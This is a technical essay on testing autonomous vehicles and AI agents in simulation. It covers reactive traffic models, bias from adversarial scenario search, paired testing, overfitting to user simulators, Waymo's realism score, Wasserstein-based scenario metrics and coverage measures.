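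Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap at the same moment. A joint model can choose "left car first" or "right car first" with equal probability, so they never both go. Under Waymo's rule, each car chooses independently. If each goes with probability one half, both start to move in a quarter of cases. One of them then has to detect the conflict and brake. A traffic model must be able to do this when an unfamiliar program drives the other car.

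*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) also requires the model to take in the updated scene ten times per second. An entry that predicts all eight seconds at the start is invalid, even if it predicts each road user separately. Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload only the resulting movements, so Waymo's check on whether they followed these rules depends on how accurately their submitted reports describe their models.

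The rule still allows copies of one network to drive both the tested car and the traffic. These copies can share habits, such as which car goes first at a junction, and the traffic may fail when it meets a driver with different habits.

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) measured how traffic models perform when they don't control one of the cars in *Beyond Simulation*. They ran each scene once with the model controlling everyone and once with the self-driving car forced to follow its recorded path. In one example, the recorded car stops at a yellow light, and the simulated car behind it doesn't react and drives into it.

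The measurement uses Waymo's realism score M, which compares 32 simulated futures with the recording on features such as speed, distance and collisions. For scene i, the change is

ΔM_i = M_i (model drives everyone) − M_i (car follows its recorded path).

A positive value means the simulation became less realistic. The researchers calculated it with and without the self-driving car in the score. Leaving the car out removes the advantage of a perfectly realistic path, but can also hide a collision with that car. They therefore counted a scene as degraded if either value exceeded 0.05, which was the gap between the tested model, TrafficBots V1.5, and the leader of Waymo's competition at the time.

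TrafficBots degraded by this much in 24.8% of 4,393 scenes. Lowering the threshold to 0.035 raised the share to 29.5%. In 10.9% of scenes, the realism of the other road users rose by more than 0.05 when the car followed its recorded path, which suggests the model had been driving the car badly.

The 24.8% covers Waymo's usual road users plus those that had directly affected the self-driving car. The next table covers only the usual ones.

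| Traffic model | Realism score | Degraded scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2 |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6 |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6 |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but degraded twice as often, so the score doesn't show whether a model can handle a driver it doesn't control. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's low rate of degradation to its training. SMART learned each movement from recorded traffic, whereas the other two were trained in simulations where they controlled every agent. SMART's low rate also makes it less likely that random variation between simulations explains the others' high rates.

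The researchers' remedy is *control dropout*, which gives each road user a 10% chance during training of following its recorded path instead of the model's choice. The model therefore trains alongside road users it doesn't control. This more than halved the share of degraded scenes and barely changed the realism score.

The concern was that a car in training may learn not to stop at yellow lights if it gets a penalty whenever the traffic drives into it there. In a test, the same collision would count against a car that had stopped correctly, and the ranking would favour cars whose driving matches the assumptions built into the traffic model.

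Testers can use this measurement to screen a traffic model, but it is a lenient check because the recorded traffic had already adapted to the recorded path. Even SMART's cars caused some collisions in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, where the tested car leaves the recorded path. Control dropout has a similar limit because it prepares the model only for human driving. Adding paths from several automated planners to the training data would probably help, as long as none of them is the planner under test.

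### Scenarios found by attacking one agent

Search programs look for scenarios in which a particular agent fails, so the scenarios they find are a poor basis for comparing that agent with others. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios. Agent A fails in 100 of them, agent B fails in 200, and both fail in 20. A tester searches for A's failures and collects 50. A fails in all 50, but B fails in about 10, because B fails in a fifth of the scenarios in which A fails. B therefore appears five times as safe as A in the collected scenarios, although it fails twice as often across all 10,000.

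Such a set can also exaggerate A's progress. If A's developers fix only those 50 failures, A's failure rate drops from 100% to zero on the set, but only from 1% to 0.5% over all 10,000 scenarios.

Pooling the results of searches against both agents helps only if each search contributes a fair share. If each contributes 50 failures, A fails in about 55 of the 100 pooled scenarios and B in about 60, which ranks the agents correctly but understates the gap between them. If the search against A contributes 80 and the search against B contributes 20, A fails in about 82 and B in about 36, which reverses the ranking.

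A better way to estimate failure rates is to fix the scenario distribution in advance and run both agents on the same scenarios sampled from it. The distribution can still include dangerous scenarios more often if the tester weights the results to correct for this, but a distribution that concentrates on A's weaknesses will make B's estimate less precise.

To measure how easily each agent can be made to fail, testers should run a separate search against each one, using the same program, starting scenarios and number of simulations. They can then compare how many failures each search finds and how likely those failures are. The result still depends on the search program. A program that gradually reduces the distance between two cars may be good at finding failures in an agent whose safety margin shrinks steadily, but bad at finding them in one that fails without warning. Repeating the comparison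 with a different kind of search would show whether the agents still rank in the same order.

Choosing tasks by one agent's results causes the same problem, even without a search program. Seshadri and colleagues chose their τ-bench tasks by GPT-4o's success rates with a simulated customer. Comparing another agent with GPT-4o on the tasks that GPT-4o never solved in those runs would be unfair, because the other agent could not do worse.

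### Running the same scenario twice

With a fixed set of scenarios, a tester can run each one with and without the tested system, as aviation researchers do to calculate the risk ratio. By comparing the two runs of each scenario, the tester can also see which near-collisions the system caused, whereas two separate random samples would show only the totals.

Pairing also makes comparisons between similar systems more precise. Suppose an old system fails in 25 encounters and a new one in 20, including 18 in which both fail. The systems differ in only 9 encounters, 7 that favour the new one and 2 that favour the old. The standard errors of the difference between their failure counts are about

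same encounters: √(7 + 2) = 3,
separate encounters: √(25 + 20) = 6.7.

Separate samples would need about five times as many encounters as a shared sample for the same precision. This advantage would nearly disappear if the two systems failed in unrelated encounters.

Chance events should match too. If a single stream of random numbers produces both the wind and the sensor errors, one extra sensor reading changes every later gust. Giving each source of chance its own stream prevents this.

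Two conversations can't be matched as closely, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply. In their paired tests of simulated users, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues kept the agent, opening request and initial files the same, then let each conversation develop in its own workspace. Testers comparing two agents can likewise fix the customer's instructions and opening message, and can repeat each pair of conversations several times to average out the remaining variation.

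### When developers learn the test

Independence can also fail because developers fit their agent to the test, which they may do by trial and error. If a team tries 36 equally good versions of a system and their test scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Waymo slows this trial and error by letting entrants submit to its test set only three times every 30 days.

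Drawing new scenarios from the same model that developers used for design solves only part of the problem. For example, the heavy smoothing of altitude in the 2008 radar data hides dives that last only a few seconds. A developer tuning an avoidance system on encounters from that model might delay its alerts because the simulated intruders rarely dive suddenly. Testing on a million new encounters from the same model would make this look like a good decision. An evaluation model built from different data or assumptions is needed to expose the mistake, just as the held-out bots in Melting Pot and Concordia expose agents that have adapted too closely to familiar partners.

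Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* how misleading a training simulator can be. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

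The assistant trained with the role-playing model learned to earn higher rewards from that model. But in a study with 283 people, it won only 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% (±3.8 points). A developer who had used the role-playing model for both training and testing would have reported an improvement that people didn't notice.

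Switching simulators revealed the problem without human participants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the other assistant also did well with role-playing models it had not encountered in training. Making the role-playing model larger did not solve the problem. In an automated test based on real conversations, a 32-billion-parameter version raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error.

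*EIBench* separates its training scenarios from its test scenarios but uses the same simulator for both. Training raised one model's score from −22.4 to +22.4. The model also improved on two other benchmarks, so it learned something general. But those benchmarks use different scales, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 44.8-point gain depends on the simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) provides a stronger check by testing agents with nine user models that took no part in training. Agents trained with its new simulator had higher overall scores with each of the nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

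A language model may also have an advantage when the customer is played by a model from its own family. Seshadri and colleagues' results show no obvious sign of this. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.8% of tasks when GPT-4o also played the customer, a lower rate than with two of the three other customer models. But results for one agent can't show how much of its success rate is due to the customer's general difficulty and how much to the pairing. GPT-4o could be a difficult customer for agents in general but less difficult for a GPT-4o agent.

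Separating the two requires at least two agents, each tested with both customers. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) used this design to study familiarity with one simulator. The researchers trained one copy of a small model with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy scored higher than the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. These gaps were within the variation between test rounds, and the researchers trained each copy only once, so the advantage may be due to chance.

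Until there is better evidence, testers should simulate the customer with models from several families and report each agent's results separately for each customer model. Readers can then see whether an agent leads only when a model from its own family plays the customer.

### When other agents adapt to the deployed system

A reactive counterpart responds to the tested agent during a scenario, but real people also learn from one encounter to the next. If pedestrians find that self-driving cars always stop for them, more of them may step into the road.

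Suppose 2% of pedestrians at the kerb step out in front of an approaching car, and a self-driving car hits 1 in 100,000 of those who do. So it hits someone about twice in 10 million approaches. If the share who step out rises to 10%, it hits someone about ten times in 10 million approaches, even though its software hasn't changed. A test based on recordings made before the increase would still give the old rate.

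In aviation, conditions changed around a deployed system because of a new rule, rather than because people reacted to the system. Aviation authorities reduced the standard vertical separation between aircraft above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The TCAS version that Kochenderfer and colleagues imitated treated aircraft within 950 feet as a possible threat at the highest altitudes, and it began to give needless alerts. They therefore lowered this limit to 850 feet in their selection test. Encounters recorded before the rule change would have contained few aircraft at the new spacing, so a test based on them could easily have missed the problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues also replaced the older encounter models, partly because airspace and traffic had changed.

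Once a system is widely used, its effects become part of its successor's environment. A new avoidance system will meet aircraft whose crews follow TCAS, so a realistic test should include their reactions. Generating these reactions with an explicit behaviour model is better than leaving an unknown number of them in the recorded tracks. The tester can then change the share of aircraft with TCAS, or the share of crews who obey it.

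People may also change how they talk to assistants. Suh and colleagues based their training simulator on conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. They built a second simulator, used only for testing, from conversations with different assistants in a different period. Testing with the second simulator can show whether an assistant depends on the habits of one group of users, but not how people will adapt to the new assistant.

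Testers can prepare for some changes by recording results separately for each type of situation. If w_k is the share of situations of type k and J_k is the agent's failure rate in them, the overall rate is

J = Σ w_k J_k.

When the shares change in field data, the tester can update w_k without rerunning the old scenarios. New kinds of behaviour require new scenarios. The tester should add these in response to what happens in use, because adding only the situations in which one agent fails would again tune the set to that agent.

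Updates also make scores from different years hard to compare. Testers can keep the old version to measure whether the agent has improved, and run earlier agents on the new version to see how they would do under current conditions.

The formula also shows in advance how much change a system can tolerate. In the pedestrian example, the car would reach a limit of five collisions in 10 million approaches if 5% of pedestrians stepped out. An operator can count how often pedestrians step out on its routes and retest the car before the share gets that high.

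## Checking that the scenarios resemble real encounters

A scenario distribution can be equally fair to all tested agents and still represent real traffic poorly. Testers check for this by comparing generated scenarios with recorded ones, but the comparison means little for features taken directly from the records. For example, generated aircraft speeds come from a table of recorded speeds, so the two speed distributions will match unless the software has a bug.

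### Features the model was not built from

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked their correlated encounter model on two features it has no variable for, crossings and slow closures. In a crossing, the aircraft that starts higher ends lower. In a slow closure, the two aircraft are already within TCAS's distance limits 40 seconds before closest approach. TCAS handles crossings differently from other encounters and works less well in slow closures, so a test of TCAS needs about the right number of each.

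| Feature | Share of 411,867 recorded encounters (%) | Share of 10,000 generated encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 12.46 | 11.42 |
| Slow closure | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The researchers took these figures as a sign that the model produces realistic encounters. The standard errors of the generated shares are

crossing: √(0.1142 × 0.8858 / 10,000) = 0.32 percentage points,
slow closure: √(0.0056 × 0.9944 / 10,000) = 0.075 percentage points.

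The recorded shares are so precise that they add almost nothing to this uncertainty. The gaps are 1.04 and 0.22 points, or about three standard errors each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 250 samples, so the model almost certainly generates too few crossings and too many slow closures.

A detectable error can still be harmless. Every model simplifies, and a large enough sample will show it. With only 1,000 generated encounters, the standard error for crossings would have been about one point, and nobody would have noticed the gap. It is more useful to compare the failure rates that the two mixes produce. Suppose an avoidance system fails in 3% of crossings and 1% of other encounters. Its overall failure rate is 1.25% with the recorded mix and 1.23% with the generated one, a difference few testers would care about.

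The surplus of slow closures could matter much more. If a system fails in half of slow closures but in 1 in 1,000 other encounters, the recorded mix gives a failure rate of 0.27% and the generated mix gives 0.38%, about 40% too high. A tester can correct this by giving each generated slow closure a weight of 0.34/0.56 = 0.61, as long as the generated slow closures are otherwise realistic.

Kochenderfer and colleagues also published histograms of speed, turn rate and other variables, so that people who write their own sampling software can check its output. They say that as few as 1,000 samples should be enough, and that faulty software is unlikely to match the histograms. This check would catch many bugs, but it would miss software that draws each variable independently from the correct overall distribution, because every histogram would still match. De Gelder and colleagues make a similar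 objection to the highway study by Feng, Yan and colleagues, which compared the distributions of speeds and of gaps between cars separately.

### Waymo's realism score

Waymo's competition for simulated road users combines several features into one score. Each recorded scene happened only once, so the score can't compare a simulator's range of possible futures with a real range. It measures how probable the simulator made the one future that occurred. In the original version, which Montali and colleagues describe, the calculation has four steps:

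1. The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, then generates 32 different futures of eight seconds each, in steps of a tenth of a second.
2. A program measures nine features of each road user. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs), and two describe position (distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road).
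3. For each feature, the program sorts the simulated values into bins. A car's speed, for example, has 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values. The likelihood q_t of the real speed at step t is the share of those values that fall into the same bin.
4. The program combines the T steps into one number per feature, m = exp( (1/T) Σ log q_t ), and takes a weighted average of the nine numbers.

Suppose a car's real speed falls into a bin that holds 40% of the simulated values at half of the steps and into a bin that holds 10% at the other half. Then m = √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

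The table shows some results from 2023. Wayformer is a Waymo model for predicting movement, and CAD and MVTE were competition entries.

| Simulator | Acceleration | Collisions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.058 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
| CAD | 0.253 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| Wayformer, most likely future repeated 32 times | 0.098 | 0.870 | 0.575 |
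| MVTE, the winner | 0.222 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| Recorded behaviour repeated 32 times | 0.330 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

Even an exact copy of the recording scores well below 1, because the program pools the values from all time steps. If a car drives at 10 m/s for half of a scene and at 5 m/s for the other half, an exact copy puts half of the speed values into each of two bins, so the likelihood is 0.5 at every step.

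Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical ceiling, but a simulator that captured human driving perfectly would probably score lower. Where real drivers might turn either way, it would have to send some of its 32 cars left and some right, while the copied recording contains only the turn the driver made. The gap between an entry's score and the ceiling therefore overstates how much the entry could improve.

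By 2025, the leading learned models scored about 0.785, but the scoring had changed, so this does not put them ahead of real drivers. Waymo had smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration, refined its collision check and added a tenth measure, for running red lights. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives a more recent ceiling. It scored recorded behaviour at 0.820 and random behaviour at 0.454, using only scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. On that scale, 0.785 would be about nine-tenths of the way from random to recorded behaviour. The comparison is rough because the scenes differ and Cornelisse used nine measures instead of ten.

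### What an average of separate measures hides

The choice of weights can determine which simulator looks more realistic. CAD matched recorded accelerations more than twice as well as the repeated Wayformer future did, but got a lower overall score, largely because the 2023 version of the score gave collisions and road departures double weight. In the version that Cornelisse examined, those two measures make up half of the score and the four measures of motion only 20%. A tester checking whether the tested car's braking would feel smooth to a passenger needs realistic accelerations from the car ahead, and should look at the acceleration measure separately.

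A simulator can also match the real distribution of every measure and still combine the measures wrongly. Suppose a real car drives at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres for half of a scene, and at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres for the other half. A simulated car has the 15-metre gap at 30 m/s and the 60-metre gap at 10 m/s. Both cars have the same distributions of speeds and gaps, so neither measure distinguishes them. Yet at 30 m/s the real car is two seconds behind the car ahead, and the simulated car is only half a second behind. If the car ahead drives at the same speed, time to collision doesn't reveal the problem either, because the gap isn't closing.

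Pooling the time steps hides timing errors in the same way. A car that brakes three seconds too late can have the same distribution of accelerations as one that brakes on time.

The collision measure records only whether a road user collides at any point in a future, so repeated collisions count once. Cornelisse copied recorded behaviour 32 times to make 32 futures, then added artificial collisions. Adding one collision to each future lowered the overall score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single future barely changed the score.

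Errors in the recordings cause a further problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, since the data come from ordinary driving. A simulator gets a higher score for reproducing these events than for avoiding them. To measure the effect, Cornelisse copied the recorded behaviour but deleted every collision and road departure. This error-free driver scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the current leaderboard. (The rank is approximate because the leaderboard uses other scenes.)

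Simulated drivers should sometimes make mistakes, as real drivers do. But a false collision, caused perhaps by a box drawn too large around a parked car, is an error in the data. A traffic model that learns to reproduce it becomes less realistic as its score rises. Among models that all score close to the ceiling, a lead of a few thousandths is therefore weak evidence of more realistic driving.

### A distance between two sets of scenarios

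de Gelder and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and other Dutch institutions, compare whole sets of scenarios with the *Wasserstein distance*. It is also known as the earth mover's distance, because it gives the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are sets of scenarios, and the work is how far each scenario has to move to become one from the other set.

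Suppose three recorded cars brake for 2, 4 and 9 seconds, and three generated ones for 3, 4 and 5 seconds. The cheapest way to match them is in order of size, which gives

(|2 − 3| + |4 − 4| + |9 − 5|) / 3 = 1.67 seconds.

Matching 2 with 5 and 9 with 3 would give an average difference of 3 seconds. The distance also detects missing variety. If all three generated cars brake for 5 seconds, their average equals the recorded average, but the distance rises to (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.67 seconds.

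In general, let z₁, z₂, … be the recorded scenarios and w₁, w₂, … the generated ones. The two sets may differ in size, so the matching can split a scenario between several partners. With T_ij as the share moved between z_i and w_j, the distance is

W(Z, G) = min Σ T_ij Δ(z_i, w_j),

where Z is the recorded set, G the generated set and Δ the distance between two individual scenarios. The shares must use up both sets completely, with every scenario counting equally within its own set.

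When a scenario has several parameters, Δ divides each by its standard deviation before combining them, so that seconds and metres become comparable. Because Δ covers all the parameters together, the distance also reflects wrong combinations of values. In the example with two speeds and two gaps, even the closest matching has to change either every speed or every gap by two standard deviations. The distance is therefore 2, although the distributions of speed and gap are identical when compared separately.

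Copying the records would give a very small distance without adding any variety. de Gelder and colleagues guard against this by splitting the recorded scenarios into a training set X, from which they build the generator, and a test set Z. Their metric is

M = W(Z, G) + 0.25 × [ W(Z, G) − W(X, G) ],

and lower values are better. The bracket is a penalty for generated scenarios that lie closer to the training records than to the test records. For example, a generator that copies might have distances of 0.80 to the test set and 0.10 to the training set, so it scores 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.975. A generator with distances of 0.82 and 0.74 scores 0.84, which is better even though it is slightly further from the test set.

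The researchers applied the metric to 1,150 recordings of a car braking ahead of another. They described each recording with 53 numbers: 50 accelerations, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap. They then used a standard mathematical method to compress these to four numbers, which preserve about 90% of the variation. To generate a scenario, a program picks a training recording at random and shifts its four numbers by small random amounts.

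Scenarios generated this way scored 0.843, compared with 0.967 for copies of the training records. Treating the four numbers as independent gave 0.99. Some simpler methods assume that the leading car's speed always follows a sine curve, and that assumption gave 2.31 at best. For cars cutting in, where there were only 289 recordings, treating the compressed numbers as independent worked about as well as modelling them jointly.

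de Gelder and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improves the metric. They needed a case in which the true distribution was known, so they treated scenarios from their own generator as real and created a test set of 10,000. For braking, the correlation between the small-sample metric and the distance to this large set was 0.974 without the penalty and about 0.99 with it. For cutting in, the penalty raised the correlation from 0.824 to about 0.98. The penalty clearly helps when recordings are few, but the artificial truth came from the method under study, and the researchers say they don't yet know why a weight of 0.25 works. Other data may need a different weight.

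### Synthetic and reported collisions

Most of these checks use ordinary driving, whereas search programs produce collisions. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, compared such collisions with real ones. The synthetic collisions came from DeepScenario, a public data set. To create it, a program searched for situations on a simulated map of San Francisco that would be dangerous for the driving software Apollo. The real collisions came from reports in California, where companies testing automated vehicles must report each collision within ten days. Of 603 reports up to June 2023, the researchers removed 254 in which a human was driving and 67 early ones that were hard to read.

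| Attribute | 282 reported collisions (%) | 1,049 synthetic collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5 | 50.8 |
| Rain | 5.0 | 49.2 |
| Daylight | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6 | 49.6 |
| Wet road | 6.0 | 49.2 |
| No unusual road conditions | 96.8 | 100 |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5 | 41.4 |
| Sideswipe | 17.4 | 34.6 |
| Broadside | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4 | 10.1 |

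About half of the synthetic collisions happened in rain because DeepScenario simulated rain and clear weather equally often. This suggests that rain hardly affected Apollo in this simulator. Either Apollo copes well with rain or the simulator doesn't represent the effects of rain properly. The lead developer of DeepScenario told Song and colleagues that the simulator had noticeable gaps. For example, a car could fly into the air after a collision, and users couldn't simulate snow or roadworks.

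The reported collisions don't show how dangerous rain is either, because the companies didn't publish how much they drove in it. About 5% of the collisions happened in rain. If 5% of the driving did too, rain made no difference to the crash rate, but if only 1% did, a car was about five times as likely to crash per mile in rain as in dry weather. Song and colleagues compare the 5% with the share of days on which it rained in San Francisco, about 19%, but a day with one shower counts as rainy, so the 19% overstates the time spent driving in rain.

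They then compared individual scenarios. After removing duplicates, they had 40 combinations of the attributes from the California data and 24 from DeepScenario, and 17 of the 24 exactly matched one of the 40. These matches are weak because the five attributes include no speeds, distances or manoeuvres. A rear-end collision on a clear, dry day, for example, can be a touch at walking pace or a crash at highway speed.

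Song and colleagues also report that the average distance to the nearest California scenario was 0.17 for synthetic scenarios and 0.68 for other California scenarios. This doesn't show that the synthetic scenarios are especially realistic, because duplicates were removed from the California data, so only a synthetic scenario can exactly match a California one.

DeepScenario also contained collisions that were absent from the reports, such as a car hitting a pedestrian in the rain. Their absence is weak evidence that they are unrealistic, because only 14 reported collisions happened in rain and only one of the 282 involved a pedestrian.

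A developer can still use these collisions to look for faults in Apollo, but their proportions don't show which collisions are common.

### Rare events

A generator can have a good average score even if it represents the most dangerous situations with almost no realism. Suppose 1 in 1,000 recorded braking scenarios is an emergency stop that lies ten standard deviations from ordinary braking. Replacing every emergency stop with ordinary braking raises the Wasserstein distance by only about 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. In the Delft study, the distances for copying the records and generating new scenarios differed by 0.124, more than ten times as much. De Gelder and colleagues warn that their generator is unlikely to produce emergency stops or reckless cut-ins if the data contain none, even with importance sampling.

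Waymo's score can even favour a simulator that leaves out rare collisions. In a simple case with one car per scene, suppose 1% of real cars collide and the first second gives no hint which ones will. A simulator with the correct collision rate gives a probability of 0.99 to what happens in 99% of scenes and 0.01 to what happens in the rest. Its average on the collision measure is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

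A simulator whose cars never collide averages 0.99, although it is less realistic.

Several entries in the 2023 competition selected futures with few collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that some drivers are distracted, and that a badly driven car should sometimes collide with simulated traffic. A program that discards futures with collisions may also discard those in which the tested car caused the collision, making the car look safer than it is.

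Testers can examine rare events separately, for instance by comparing how drivers brake in generated and real encounters when the gap is below one second. But real data on rare events are scarce. A rate estimated from ten recorded emergency stops has a relative standard error of about 32%, so testers couldn't tell if a generator produced a quarter too many or too few.

### Other places, periods and vehicles

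How researchers split their data determines how far a good result applies. The Delft study used recordings from 63 hours of driving by 20 people, all in the same car on a prescribed route that was mostly highway. A random split puts the same drivers and roads in both the training and test sets, so a good result can show that the generator fits more driving of this kind, but not that it fits city traffic or driving in another country. Reserving all the scenes from four drivers for the test set would be a harder check, and reserving a whole section of the route would be harder still.

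Kochenderfer and colleagues checked their model against features they had not used to build it, but they took those features from the same nine months of radar data. The data run from December to August, so they contain no autumn. The comparison also covers the whole country together, so it could miss regional differences. If 9% of encounters in one half of the country were crossings and 16% in the other, a national model with 12.5% would pass the check but fit neither half. Researchers could build a version from the western radars and compare it with the eastern ones, or build one from winter and spring and compare it with summer. No split of the 2008 data can show whether the model fits drones, because the data contain few if any.

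Testers can check more directly by comparing a simulated failure rate with the agent's later record. Suppose a simulation predicts two collisions per million miles and the car then drives five million miles. The tester should expect ten collisions, with a standard error of about three. A record of 14 would be consistent with the prediction, but 25 would not. For failures as rare as near mid-air collisions, this comparison could take many years, so testers would have to start with more common events, such as avoidance alerts or hard braking.

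For language-model agents, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues similarly compared rankings by simulated users with rankings by real users. For cars, Stocco and colleagues tested driving in simulated and physical environments and found gaps between the two, according to Song and colleagues.

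## Measuring what the scenarios leave out

Comparing generated scenarios with recorded ones can't reveal a situation that is missing from both. To look for such gaps, testers use a list of situations and measure coverage, which is the percentage of the list that the tests include. Coverage of 100% means only that the tests include everything on that list, and the same tests could have a different coverage on another list.

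### Ranges and combinations

The simplest list of scenarios takes values at regular steps across each parameter's range, such as every 2 m/s for speeds from 10 to 30 m/s. Dangerous values can lie between the steps. Schütt and colleagues cite an experiment by Mori and others, who tested a perception neural network at grid points and used the results to predict its behaviour in between. Smaller steps made the predictions more accurate only up to a point, because the network's behaviour had outliers and fluctuations that a grid can miss.

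A grid of tests guarantees something about the values between them only if the tester knows a limit on how fast the outcome can change. Suppose the closest distance between two cars changes by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s change in speed. If two neighbouring tests, 2 m/s apart, both end with the cars 1 metre apart, no speed between them can bring the cars closer than 0.5 metres. Such a limit is plausible for braking distances, but much less so for a perception network whose errors appear suddenly.

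Conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so testers count the combinations of conditions that their scenarios cover. Wotawa (2022) presents this approach, called combinatorial testing, as a way to identify critical driving scenarios. In an invented example, a car travels at 15 m/s and starts to brake half a second after it sees a pedestrian. It sees pedestrians from 40 metres away by day and 25 metres in the dark, and brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. It therefore needs about 24 metres to stop on a dry road and 36 metres on a wet one, so it fails to stop in time only when it is dark and the road is wet.

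| Road | Light | Pedestrian | Sees pedestrian at (m) | Needs to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | day | waits | 40 | 24 |
| dry | dark | crosses | 25 | 24 |
| wet | day | crosses | 40 | 36 |
| wet | dark | waits | 25 | 36 |

These four tests include all six values and all twelve pairs, and the car passes every test. But they include only four of the eight triples. One of the missing triples is a pedestrian crossing a wet road in the dark, where the car would need 36 metres to stop but would have only 25.

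Ten factors with five values each form 1,125 pairs of values, 15,000 triples and about 9.8 million complete combinations. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and 25 tests can cover at most a fifth of the triples. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, which is usually practical in simulation, but those tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when four factors take particular values.

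Coverage of recorded driving also falls as the list gets finer. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) examined 113,767 segments of driving, averaging about 35 seconds each. Only five combinations of features never appeared, and each joined a road feature with a traffic feature. In a finer classification that used both groups of features, about half the combinations were missing. Some missing combinations may be impossible, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, and testers have to remove those before the coverage percentage means much.

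### Named categories

Grouping scenarios into categories such as "cut-in" or "emergency braking" gives a shorter list than naming each scenario. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is meant to work. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object that this method relies on tags chosen by experts, so it can't detect a kind of scenario that has no tag.

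Roßberg and colleagues instead used a neural network to form the categories. It sorted three-second recordings of traffic on German highways into 64, 128 or 253 groups of similar scenes. With more groups, the scenes within each were more alike, but the network became no better at predicting whether a driver would change lanes next. They found no reliable way to choose the number of groups, so these categories also depend on a human choice.

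*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that dividing all scenarios into categories doesn't reduce the overall test effort. For example, a single test with a cut-in at 20 m/s would count as covering the "cut-in" category, although the car might fail at 30 m/s.

The tested agent's behavior can also change which category a scenario belongs to. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a car is supposed to move into a gap between two others. One version of the software changes lanes and leaves too little distance. Another keeps larger margins and stays in its lane, so the test no longer contains a lane change. Testers should therefore calculate coverage from what happened in each run, not from what they planned.

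### Interactions between automated cars

Most driving tests place one automated car among simulated drivers. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe a case where an automated car avoids a simulated driver. When a second automated car replaces that driver, with the same starting points and destinations, the two cars collide because each reacts to the other. Their program, EVITA, generates tests for several automated cars at once and tries to cover many kinds of interaction.

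EVITA records an interaction when two conditions hold:

1. A car replans its path between one moment and the next.
2. Another car, a traffic light or a road sign is a likely cause.

One of the two tested systems, FrenetiX, computes a new path at every step even if nothing has happened. EVITA therefore compares the old and new planned positions for the same future moments, and counts a change only if the distances between them add up to more than a threshold. For the other system, Apollo, EVITA reads the planner's messages, which include the reason for a new path.

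The program then sorts interactions by how far the end of the planned path moved forwards, backwards or sideways. A genetic algorithm favours scenarios with many interactions, a mix of types unlike those in earlier scenarios, and few cars.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with only one other program, DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They tested FrenetiX on five highway and suburban road networks and Apollo on one city map, and repeated each experiment ten times. With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more distinct collisions on every network. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, while DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types. EVITA also found more speeding, more failures at traffic lights, and slightly more at stop signs.

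The researchers conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their results for FrenetiX fit this, but those for Apollo don't. On Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest produced similar numbers of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied even though it found fewer types of collision. EVITA is evidently good at finding collisions, but interaction coverage may not be the whole reason.

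The definition also leaves out the dangerous case where one car fails to notice another. The car doesn't change its path, so EVITA records no interaction. The program would still record a resulting collision, but its search doesn't directly select for collisions caused this way. All the automated cars in a run also used the same software, so the results don't show how cars from different manufacturers would interact.

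### Estimating the share of unseen types

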